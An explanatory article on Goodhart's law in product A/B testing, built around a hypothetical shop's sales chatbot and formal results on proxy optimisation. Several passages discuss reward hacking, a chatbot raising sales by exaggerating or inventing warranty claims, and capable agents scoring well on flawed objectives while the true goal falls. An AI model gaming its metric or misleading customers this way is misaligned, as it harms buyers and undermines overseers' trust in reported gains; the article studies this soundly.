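# Goodhart's law in product optimisation: how a gain in one metric can hide harm to safety and fairness

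## What a product experiment measures

Product optimisation is the practice of changing a website, app or AI system a little at a time and keeping the changes that raise a chosen metric, such as sales, clicks or user approval. Goodhart's law is that a metric tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. The law applies to A/B tests, the experiments companies use to decide whether a change has worked. A company can run an A/B test correctly and measure its chosen metric accurately while making the product less safe or less fair, because the test measures only what the company chose to count.

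These tests are still worth running because people are poor at predicting which product changes will work. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft ran more than 20,000 experiments a year. The main reason they gave was that about two thirds of the ideas promising enough to build failed to improve the intended metric. For search engines, which engineers had already tuned for years, the failure rate was 80 to 90%. Staff can also underrate good ideas. A small change to the titles of adverts on Microsoft's search engine Bing, which staff had rated a low priority, was worth over $100 million a year.

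### How an A/B test works

A hypothetical online shop has a sales assistant on its website, a chat program that uses a language model to answer visitors' questions and recommend products. The shop has built a new version of the assistant and is deciding whether to switch to it.

The shop starts by splitting its visitors at random. As each person arrives, software in effect tosses a coin to decide whether they see the old assistant (the "control") or the new one (the "treatment"), until 160,000 visitors have seen each. If the shop instead switched everyone to the new assistant and compared this month's sales with last month's, a holiday or a rival's price cut could explain any difference. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) explains that under random assignment such outside influences fall evenly on both groups, and only the change itself consistently differs between them.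 A difference in behaviour beyond what chance would produce is therefore an effect of the change, but only if the random split worked. One sign that it failed is a "sample ratio mismatch", where the sizes of the two groups depart from the planned ratio by more than chance would explain.

Next the shop compares the conversion rate for each assistant. The conversion rate is the share of visitors who do what the seller wants, such as buy or subscribe. Here it is the average score when each visitor scores 1 for buying something and 0 for not buying. With the old assistant, 6,400 of the 160,000 visitors buy, which is 4.0%. With the new one, 6,720 of 160,000 buy, which is 4.2%. The rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 5%.

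Could that be luck? Two random groups would rarely buy at exactly the same rate even if both saw the same assistant. Statisticians measure the expected wobble in the difference with its standard error, which for two conversion rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and *n* visitors per group is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

For the shop, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points, so the observed gap is nearly three standard errors wide. If the two assistants sold equally well, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in about 4 tests out of 1,000, which gives a p-value of 0.004. By convention, experimenters call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and the shop's is well below that. The size of the gain is much less certain than its existence. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs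 from about 0.06 to 0.34 percentage points.

The shop chose groups of 160,000 visitors because that size gives it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 4.0% to 4.2%. Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric*, a guide from the company's experimentation team, gives 80% as the usual standard. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users, as Kohavi and colleagues point out, so a rise of 0.1 points would require roughly 640,000 visitors per version. The shop chose its sample size to detect a change in purchases, which are common events.

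Companies tend to choose which version to launch by applying a standard procedure to the experiment's results, which *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) calls a decision rule. The simplest rule is to launch the version with the largest effect on the chosen outcome. Under that rule, the shop switches to the new assistant, probably within a week or two of starting the test. The typical A/B test at Microsoft lasts seven days, according to *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, another guide from the same team.

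### The number and the goal behind it

The shop ultimately wants customers who get what they need, trust it and come back for years. It can't observe any of that in seven days, so it uses this week's conversion rate as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure.

Everyone who runs product experiments has to measure a substitute for the outcome they care about. Microsoft's guide considers a few alternatives, all of which have drawbacks. A company's share price doesn't respond to a small change in one product. Surveying users about every change would annoy them, and the replies would come from a skewed sample. Even the share of people who use a product in a given month takes months to measure, so teams use a quicker measure, such as the number of days each user is active.

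The headline metric is the one number by which a company judges whether a change succeeded. For the shop, it is the conversion rate. More careful companies construct an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), a single measure, often a weighted combination, chosen to represent long-term success in experiments. An OEC is hard to design because it has to reflect long-term aims and still move within a short test. Kohavi and colleagues give sessions per user as a key ingredient, reasoning that people who return more often probably find the product useful. That is sensible, but sessions per user is still a proxy, because people can return often to something that is bad for them.

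A real experiment shows how far a conversion rate can and cannot take you. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a chatbot that a large cross-border shopping platform tried out on 44,614 shoppers who had asked a question before buying. The control group received an automatic message that no customer service was available, and the treatment group got the chatbot. Conversion rose by 21.7% in relative terms, from about 6.0% to 7.3%, and sales by 16.3%. (Silence is a weak opponent. Shoppers served by the chatbot with human agents as backup spent 11.5% more than shoppers served by human agents alone, a less certain result.)

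The researchers describe the conversion rate as a widely used proxy for consumer experience, but they recognised that a chatbot might sell more by inventing facts or by being too persuasive. Higher sales would then reflect "distorted choices" rather than happier customers. So they checked two other outcomes. The share of orders that customers returned within a year did not change significantly, and the share of ratings with four or five stars rose slightly, though the statistical evidence for that rise was weak.

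This is only partly reassuring. As the researchers note, customers who find returning a product too much trouble don't show up in the return rate, and a customer who never discovers that a claim was false has no reason to complain about it in a review. Reading the conversations would have been a more direct check, but the platform withheld the transcripts for confidentiality and privacy reasons. The study therefore establishes that the chatbot sold more, but not whether it told shoppers the truth.

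### Microsoft's classification of metrics

Experimenters have long known that one number isn't enough to judge a change. Dmitriev and colleagues report that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to release the change. They sort the metrics into four kinds by purpose. The table lists these, with a possible example of each from the shop.

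| Kind of metric | What a team uses it for | Microsoft's examples | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Checking whether the experiment ran properly | Data loss, sample ratio mismatch | Whether each assistant got its planned half of the visitors |
| Overall evaluation criterion | Judging whether the change succeeded | Session success rate, session count | Conversion rate |
| Local feature and diagnostic | Working out where a movement came from | Click-through rate, messages received | Share of visitors who open the chat |
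| Guardrail | Catching damage elsewhere | Page load time, crash rate, abandonment rate | Serious complaints of having been misled |

Local metrics, which cover only one part of a page, are the easiest to raise and to misread. Dmitriev and colleagues report that a team can very easily raise the click rate for one element of a search results page by drawing clicks away from its neighbours, but that raising the rate for the whole page is very hard. A team that judged itself only by its own element would therefore report a success even when clicks had only moved from one part of the page to another.

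To catch that sort of thing, companies track guardrail metrics, which a change is not meant to improve but must not make materially worse. Almost any new feature makes a web page load slightly more slowly, so teams at Microsoft accept small increases in page load time and generally refuse large ones. Statisticians use non-inferiority tests to approach the problem of how much worse a guardrail metric may get.

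### What guardrails usually count

Guardrails do stop launches. At the home-rental company Airbnb, an automatic system flagged about 25 experiments a month for review, and staff eventually stopped about five of them, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). That account gives page load time and revenue as examples, which is typical. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* recommends watching speed, crashes, revenue and use of the rest of the app, along with signs of dissatisfaction such as how often users contact support or uninstall. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), a paper on changes that appear to make no difference, gives server delays and server errors as examples of "non-negotiable health metrics", meaning the health of the computer system.

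Published research shows the same imbalance. *A/B Testing* (2023), a systematic review of 141 studies, counted 493 uses of metrics in experiments. Engagement, clicks, money and page or product views made up about four fifths of them, and technical performance another tenth. Measures of unwanted effects, such as abandonment or cancelled subscriptions, appeared 34 times, and user feedback, which includes customer complaints, appeared 17 times. The review has no category for safety or fairness. Some companies keep their metrics secret, so actual practice may be somewhat better, but it would have to be much better to change the conclusion that most guardrails protect technical performance or income.

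### What a safety or fairness guardrail could count

A safety guardrail needs a countable event. For the shop, serious complaints are the obvious candidate. They concern real harm to customers, but they arrive late, and many people with a grievance never write in.

A company whose product runs on a language model can also count harmful outputs directly. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* recommends tracking the percentage of users' prompts and of the model's responses that an automatic content filter blocks, alongside cost, speed and usefulness. Such a count is inexpensive and available immediately, but it is only as accurate as the filter. A filter designed to detect abusive or dangerous text would probably not block a polite but false statement about a warranty.

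Signs of self-harm are harder to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also tracked how often the model's replies in such conversations fell short of the behaviour it wanted. This is closer to what a guardrail needs, since it measures the product rather than the state its users arrive in. Both numbers are uncertain because these conversations are rare. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a test that is right 99% of the time will flag about a hundred healthy people for each sick one, and automatic detectors of rare conversations have the same problem. Human judgement doesn't settle the matter either, since the clinicians whom OpenAI asked to rate replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77%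 of the time.

A fairness guardrail measures a gap between groups of people, in either errors or outcomes. The shop could compare how often the assistant gives wrong answers to customers writing in their first language and to those writing in their second, or how many customers in each group end up with something they didn't want. A product can have one of these gaps without the other. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), who worked at the professional network LinkedIn, argue in *Fairness through Experimentation* that women may drift away from a product even when its algorithm appears to treat them the same as men, and that a company should care if they do. They also worry about groups nobody thought to monitor, such as people with few professional contacts, so they added a general measure of inequality between users to LinkedIn's A/B tests.

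### The shop's result

With the old assistant, 1 visitor in 10,000 makes a serious complaint about being misled, for example about whether a jacket was waterproof or returns were free. Among the 160,000 visitors in the control group, that is about 16 complaints, compared with 6,400 purchases.

The new assistant brought in an estimated 320 extra buyers. It could have done so by explaining the products better or by exaggerating, because a purchase scores 1 in either case. The shop has good evidence that the new version sells more, but purchase counts don't show whether it misleads more people, or which people it misleads.

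## What Goodhart's law says and when it holds

The shop's conversion rate may have been a fair guide to good service before the shop began using it to choose assistants. Goodhart's law implies that it may not remain one, but people state the law in ways that mean quite different things. Researchers who have expressed the law mathematically have found that optimising an imperfect metric can be harmless, useless or very damaging, depending largely on the kind of errors in the metric.

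### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about money by Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't set it directly, so they began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with incomes. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the surge in inflation could explain some of that, but it struck Goodhart that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in the very measures the banks had chosen as targets.

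At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart suggested that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside and based it on a limited set of observations, not a theory.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made the related claim in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will try to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's example was school tests, which can be good indicators of learning under normal teaching. Once teachers aim to raise scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

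The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay "Improving ratings", which was about the auditing of British universities and drew on earlier work by Keith Hoskin.

Goodhart's claim is about prediction. He observed that a relationship that held in past data tends to stop holding, but did not address whether anyone is harmed. Campbell's claim includes harm, because he adds that the activity being measured gets worse too. Strathern's version is the strongest, since it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and allows no exceptions. Taken literally, it is false, as the mathematics below shows. Campbell's version is the most relevant to safety and fairness. *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, by alexwlchan, quotes the researcher Cat Hicks on the technology industry, where she thinks "most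 of the time we mean Campbell's law".

Goodhart also pointed out that authorities that set a target like to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own behaviour or ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. A product team that reports on its own launch has a similar temptation.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

None of these wordings explains why a relationship would break down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

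*Regressional* failure comes from using an imperfect measure to choose the best option. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and so gets tall players who are less good than their height suggested. Similarly, if the shop tries many versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the best week of sales, that version is probably good but also had a lucky week.

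In *extremal* failure, optimisation pushes the product into a range where the old relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Shoppers who chat with the assistant for two minutes might be happier than those who chat for one, because they got their questions answered. A version tuned to maximise chatting time could keep people talking for forty minutes, and those people are probably stuck. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for this. Analysts may have fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range of data, such as a straight line to a curve, or the world may behave differently at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change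 is sudden.

*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. An explainer from Lancaster University gives the example of policy-makers who try to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings, but couples marry and have children anyway. In the shop, customers who save items to a wish list may tend to stay for years because they like the shop. If the assistant starts adding items to people's lists unasked, the lists will grow without making customers more loyal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against a learned score, gives a similar example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but choosing answers for their length needn't make them better.

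*Adversarial* failure requires other people with goals of their own. If the shop's assistant recommends products with high ratings, outside sellers have a reason to buy fake reviews. Goodhart returned to this problem in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models a statistician who publishes a scoring formula, like those lenders use, and people who can then falsify their details at a cost. When the cost rises with the square of the falsification, doubling the weight on a detail doubles how much people falsify it and quadruples the resulting error in the score.

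A statistician who knows what cheating costs people can correct that error by working out how much everyone will cheat and subtracting it. The predictions are then as accurate as before, but people still waste effort on cheating that gains them nothing. Hennessy and Goodhart also cite other work in which differences between people make a complete correction impossible. To make the correction, the shop would need to know what a fake review costs each of its sellers, and it probably doesn't.

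### Choosing the best of 1,000

The regressional case is simple enough to work through in full. Imagine that the shop generates 1,000 versions of its assistant and gives each one a score *M*, which is the version's true value *G* plus an error *ξ*:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Both *G* and *ξ* follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. They are independent, so knowing a version's true value doesn't help predict its error. The shop sees only the scores and picks the version with the highest one.

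The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score will average about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

The winner's true value is much lower. Since *G* and *ξ* have the same distribution, each supplies half of the total on average. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of apparent gain come from *ξ*. Picking it was still the right decision, because a version chosen at random would be worth 0 on average. If the shop could see true values directly, it would find a version worth about 3.2.

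A more precise metric wastes less. For independent normal quantities the rule is

average *G* given *M* = *M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*))

so if the error has a quarter of the variance of the true value, 80% of the winning score is real. Anyone who knows the two variances can correct the exaggeration by scaling the scores down, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. The correction leaves the ranking alone, because every score shrinks by the same proportion.

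In a product experiment, *ξ* has two parts. One is sampling noise, which comes from chance differences in which visitors arrive, and larger experiments reduce it. The other is the gap between what the metric counts and what the company wants, such as between how many customers buy this week and how many are glad they bought. That gap would not narrow even if the shop tested each version on ten million people.

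*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an early version of the four-part scheme, objects that the regressional case doesn't feel like something the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some merit. In the example above, the true value is on average half the score, whether the score is 4.6 or 1. The relationship between the two didn't collapse under pressure, although selecting for high scores made the gap between them larger.

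### When errors can be enormous

The true value keeps rising in that example because of an assumption about the bell curve, or normal distribution, which makes very large errors practically impossible. Many real quantities have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but more common than a normal distribution would predict.

Suppose instead that 999 of the 1,000 scores in the example are exactly right, but a logging fault adds 20 points to one version at random. That version wins, though its true value is 0 on average, no better than a blind pick. Yet this metric does better on the usual test, correlation with true value, scoring about 0.85 against 0.71 when the errors were normal (1 is perfect agreement). The shop would do better to pick at random from the top ten versions, which would give an average true value of about 2.4 because nine of the ten really are good.

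El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results of this kind for several distributions. They imagine a company that ranks its options by the metric and keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction, and they calculate how the true value of the remaining options changes. If the errors are normally distributed, there is little to worry about, because the correlation between the metric and true value among the remaining options falls towards zero extremely slowly, and the true value keeps rising.

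They then tried errors that follow a power law, a heavy-tailed pattern in which the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks only as a power of *x*. True values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the case they plotted, the errors were so small overall that the metric's correlation with true value was above 0.99999. As the company became more selective, the average true value of its remaining options rose at first, then fell sharply and eventually returned to 0.5, the average with no selection.

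The fall happens because power-law errors overshoot a higher threshold by more. In one setting, an error that exceeds *x* does so by *x*/1.5 on average. If the bar is a score of 3, a worthless version needs an error of at least 3 to clear it, and on average overshoots by 2 and scores 5. A perfect version, with a true value of 1, needs an error of only 2, so it overshoots by about 1.3 and scores about 4.3. Among the versions that clear a high bar, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher, and raising the bar further removes the better ones first.

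El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective a company can safely be when errors are like this. If the correlation between metric and goal is 0.9, the company shouldn't narrow its options much beyond the top half. At 0.99, it can narrow them to about the top 14%. To pick safely from the top 1%, it needs a correlation of 0.99995, which few business metrics could come near.

These limits assume that the goal itself has a ceiling. If true values also have heavy tails, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier one. When the goal does, the metric becomes an excellent guide among the highest scores, because an enormous score then most likely reflects an enormous real benefit. This may describe some product ideas, such as the very profitable change to Bing's advert titles. Even when the error has the heavier tail, the damage can appear only under very strong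 selection. In one example, it began only when the company was keeping about one option in four million.

A simulation in the same paper is closer to a real product. A program recommends content to a simulated user for 100 rounds, adjusting after each reply, while the user's taste drifts towards what the program has already shown. The metric estimates the user's satisfaction but assumes a slower drift than the true one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tested 100,000 random settings for the program and found a correlation of 0.8 between the metric and true satisfaction. The best setting had a true satisfaction score of 56,539, but the setting that scored highest on the metric had a true score of 986, less than 2% of that. They don't offer this as proof that real recommendation systems behave this way, but it shows that a small mistake about people can make a metric favour a very poor setting, even when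 the metric tracks satisfaction well on average.

### Strong, weak and benign effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect *weak* when optimising the metric further does not help the goal, and *strong* when it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* category and redefine the other two by where the goal ends up. The table gives their definitions.

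| Effect | What happens as the metric rises without limit | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The metric stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | The metric stops being informative at the top, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Normal goal, smaller normal error |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum | Goal with a ceiling, independent power-law error |
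| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is lowest |

The two papers classify one important case differently. When power-law errors make the goal fall from its peak back to the unselected average, El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong, because further optimisation is lowering the goal. Under the 2025 definitions the effect is only weak, since the average isn't the minimum.

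The main contribution of the 2025 paper is to drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. Under that assumption, a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above any given threshold. Selecting by score may then achieve nothing, but on average it can't leave a company with something worse than a random pick. A worse result on average is possible only if the error depends on the goal.

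Majka and El-Mhamdi found that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, dependence between them changes the size of the effect but not its nature. For example, if the goal has four times the variance of the error and the two are independent, 80% of a very high score comes from the goal. That share falls to 71% if the metric tends to overrate good options (a correlation of 0.5 between goal and error) and rises to 100% if it tends to underrate them (a correlation of −0.5). In all three cases, the goal keeps rising with the metric.

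When the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, raising the bar can lower the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which the goal can't go below zero and large errors occur mainly when the goal is small. Raising the bar then drives the goal towards zero. For one choice of tail, doubling the bar cuts the expected goal to a quarter. A lighter tail makes the decline faster, because in this construction an extreme error then requires a lower goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already described a worse possibility, where the goal has no floor and becomes infinitely bad, even though the metric's errors average out to zero at every level of the goal.

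These constructed examples don't establish that any real product behaves the same way. But there is good reason to suspect dependence when harm can raise a metric. An assistant that invents a warranty sells more than it deserves to because it is serving the customer badly, so the largest errors in the sales metric coincide with the worst service.

### Problems that resemble Goodhart's law

Some metrics never tracked the goal, even before anyone optimised them. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, separates the problem of choosing a metric close to the goal from the problem of how people respond once it is in use. If the number of messages in a chat never had anything to do with whether the customer got help, a company that maximises messages has chosen a bad metric, and no relationship has collapsed. A company can tell the two problems apart by checking whether the metric tracked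 the goal before anyone optimised it. The shop's conversion rate could be an example of either problem. A purchase has always scored 1 whether or not the assistant told the truth. But if past assistants sold more mainly by explaining products better, sales were a guide to good service, and choosing assistants by their sales could end that relationship.

An openly accepted trade-off is different again. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* defines a Goodhart failure partly by disappointment: someone changes the proxy expecting the goal to improve with it, and the goal improves less than they expected. When teams at Microsoft accept a slightly slower page in return for a useful feature, they know what they are giving up, so they haven't been misled. The same could be true of a shop that knowingly accepted a few more complaints for more sales. Its customers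 might object strongly, but to the shop's priorities rather than to a faulty measurement.

Surrogation happens when people forget that a measure is not the goal and treat it as if it were. Psychologists and accounting researchers have studied it in experiments. Business of Government (2019) gives the example of an organisation that tracks customer experience with survey scores, and whose employees come to believe that the strategy is to maximise those scores. Surrogation and Goodhart failures can occur separately. Software that picks the best-selling assistant can cause a Goodhart failure without believing anything, and a manager can confuse sales with service while both are still rising. Together they are dangerous because a manager who no longer distinguishes the measure from the goal won't look for a gap between them.

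### The conditions for harm

Goodhart's law holds only under certain conditions, which the popular wording leaves out. People have to optimise the metric hard enough for its errors to determine the outcome. Generating thousands of versions and keeping the best seller, or training a model directly on sales, optimises much harder than choosing between two assistants. How much optimisation a metric can withstand depends on the size of its errors and, above all, on how extreme they can get compared with real differences in value.

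Goodhart's law also requires some way to score well without serving the goal. This can happen through extreme luck, behaviour outside the range that past data covered, a change that moves the number while bypassing the goal, or people who profit from gaming the metric. It can also happen when the metric omits a quality altogether, a case with its own theory. If none of these applies and the proxy's errors are modest and unrelated to the goal, a company should keep optimising the proxy but expect a smaller real gain than the one it measures.

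Optimising a metric leaves the product worse than not optimising it only if the options that score best also tend to be bad ones. This can happen because the metric's errors are largest where the product does worst on the real goal, because the usual relationship between metric and goal reverses at extreme values, or because directly changing the metric's value does damage.

Nobody knows how often real products meet these conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between algorithms and their users produces heavy-tailed errors, though they call part of their argument speculative. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose measuring which kinds of task have heavy-tailed metrics, so that engineers would know where to be careful. Errors are difficult to measure because an error is the distance between the metric and the goal, and companies use a metric because they can't observe the goal.

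## Why qualities left out of the metric get worse

The shop's conversion rate leaves out honesty altogether. Economists and AI researchers have developed a general argument that optimising such a metric will lower the qualities it omits. The argument has four premises:

1. The value of a product depends on several qualities.
2. The metric rewards only some of them.
3. The qualities compete for something limited, such as money, staff time or space on a screen.
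4. The optimiser, meaning whoever or whatever is raising the metric, is strong enough to use up every way of raising it that costs the other qualities nothing.

Once an optimiser runs out of ways to raise the metric without harming anything else, it can raise the metric further only by making something the metric omits worse. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the metric contains no random error.

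### A reply of 100 words

Suppose the shop limits its assistant's replies to 100 words. Some words help to sell the product, and others protect the customer, such as a warning that a jacket isn't waterproof. If a reply has *a* selling words and *b* protective words, let its value be

√*a* + √*b*

The square roots make the first few words of each kind matter more than later ones. Suppose also that the shop's metric depends on *a* alone.

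| Reply | Selling words, *a* (the metric) | Protective words, *b* | Unused words | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10.0 |
| All spare words go to selling | 75 | 25 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Selling words replace most warnings | 90 | 10 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Selling words replace all warnings | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Best possible split | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 |

Increasing the number of selling words from 25 to 75 raises the metric without lowering any other quality. After that, each new selling word replaces a protective one. The replies that use all 100 words form the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no measure can improve without another getting worse. By the end, the metric has quadrupled, but the value has returned to its starting level.

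Early success with a metric is therefore poor evidence about later optimisation. If the shop had compared the metric with true value at every step from 25 to 75 selling words, it would have found a correlation above 0.99. That evidence would be sound, but only for replies that still had spare words. Each gain in the metric uses up some of those words, and the metric doesn't show how many are left.

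The damage is also small at first. Cutting the first protective word lowers the value by about 0.04, while cutting the last one lowers it by 0.95. A shop that checked true value just after the turning point could easily mistake the loss for noise.

Trade-offs become unavoidable once the free improvements run out, but they can begin earlier. A reply can go from 25 to 50 selling words by using spare words, which raises its value to 12.1, or by deleting all its warnings, which lowers its value to 7.1. Both changes raise the metric to 50, so optimising for the metric alone doesn't favour the free improvement.

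### How far the value can fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this argument. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Increasing any attribute benefits the person but uses more of a shared, limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world bit by bit to raise its objective as high as it can.

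Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute in the objective and score higher, so the process wouldn't have settled. In the shop's case, the process ends with the reply that has no warnings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such an end state isn't necessarily bad. If the website always displays the returns policy beside the chat, the customer may lose little when the assistant stops mentioning it.

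The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation does much greater harm. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when the benefit of adding more of each attribute shrinks towards zero while the resources needed to add it do not, and each attribute contributes separately to the total benefit and the total resources used. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. For any level of utility, however bad, some minimum is low enough to guarantee that optimisation eventually brings the person's utility down to that level or below. The result holds whichever attributes the designer put in the objective, as long as some are missing, and whichever method the robot uses.

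The 100-word reply illustrates only part of this, because a reply can't contain fewer than zero warnings, though it can contain lies. Suppose false promises can push *b* below zero, and each point below zero adds a point to *a* and subtracts a point from the value. Twenty points of false promises would raise the metric to 120 and lower the value to about −9. Further lies would keep raising the metric and lowering the value, because the loss from each lie stays the same while the benefit of more selling shrinks.

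Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the metric included only the first two, overall utility rose, levelled off and then fell. Every other pair of attributes also left the designer worse off than at the start. The simulation used an invented formula, not data from a real platform. The theorem shows where optimisation ends but not how soon the harm begins.

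One of the two remedies they studied is for the robot to hold every omitted quality at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen metric is a real gain. For the shop, that means keeping 25 protective words and stopping at a value of 13.7, slightly below the best possible 14.1. This only works if someone knows which qualities to hold constant.

The other remedy is to keep updating the metric to include the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. With 75 selling words and 25 protective ones, another protective word is worth about 0.10 and another selling word about 0.06, so the shop should start rewarding protective words. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this approach improves matters as long as the robot moves slowly between reviews and lowers omitted attributes only when that benefits the ones in the metric. Without the second assumption,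 a robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and switching it off at once is the best protection against the worst case in their model.

### Whether the premises hold

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, start from two axioms few people would deny, that a product has several qualities and that companies measure only some of them. They argue that the measured share will shrink as AI systems gain tools. An assistant with 10 tools, such as a stock search and a refund form, has 45 pairs of tools that may work together well or badly, and one with 20 tools has 190. Only some pairs interact, but if that share stays constant, a company would have to expand its testing roughly with the square of the number of tools to keep up.

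Wang and Huang are less convincing when they argue that a single overall score can't solve the problem, because it compresses every quality into one number. In their own model, true value is one number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent rewarded with exactly that sum would make the ideal choice. A single score does harm when it gives some qualities the wrong weight or none at all. In practice, nobody knows how to measure all the qualities and weight them correctly.

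The premise that qualities compete is easier to dispute. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the standard economic distinction between substitutes and complements. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. Some of the shop's options would help every quality. If the assistant looked up product details in a reliable database instead of guessing, it would probably sell more and mislead fewer people. Wang and Huang accept that omitted qualities can "free-ride" on measured ones in this way. They argue that this reduces the distortion without removing it, since some omitted qualities will be only loosely connected to anything the company measures.

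Budgets can also grow. Economic models often fix them, as in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), where an AI agent divides a set capacity between useful services and a task its owner never authorised. But a company can hire more staff or buy a better language model, which lets it improve some qualities without making others worse. It has to trade one quality against another again only when it has used up those improvements, so a quality left out of the metric could improve for years while a product is developing quickly.

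Wang and Huang prove that an agent will put less effort into omitted qualities than is ideal, but this doesn't mean it will put in less than before. Their model allows for an agent whose behaviour partly reflects the true goal, perhaps because of earlier training, and partly the metric. In the 100-word reply, putting a quarter of the weight on the metric and three quarters on true value gives 64 selling words and 36 protective ones. That is fewer protective words than the ideal 50 but more than the original 25, and the value of 14.0 is almost the best possible. With half the weight on the metric, protective words fall to 20. Whether an omitted quality gets worse than it was can thus depend on how heavily the metric influences behaviour.

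### Weak and strong optimisation

The remaining premise, that the optimiser is strong, is often false at first. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that optimising an imperfect objective by the right amount can produce a better outcome than not optimising at all, a result they call Goldilocks' law. They measure optimisation by how strongly the objective pulls an agent away from a set of default behaviours. However little information about the designer's preferences goes into the objective, some combination of objective and strength of pull will improve on the default.

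Marklund and colleagues also give conditions under which an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed objective does catastrophically worse than one that acts at random, unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information. These conditions are demanding. In the basic version, learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, and in a second version the agent can generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. People can usually infer more than that from a few examples, so the theorem is a reason to worry about very capable systems but doesn't predict what will happen to a shop's sales assistant. They also note that most documented cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective, have been benign.

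In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found in experiments that more capable agents often scored higher than less capable ones on a flawed objective but lower on the true one, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts.

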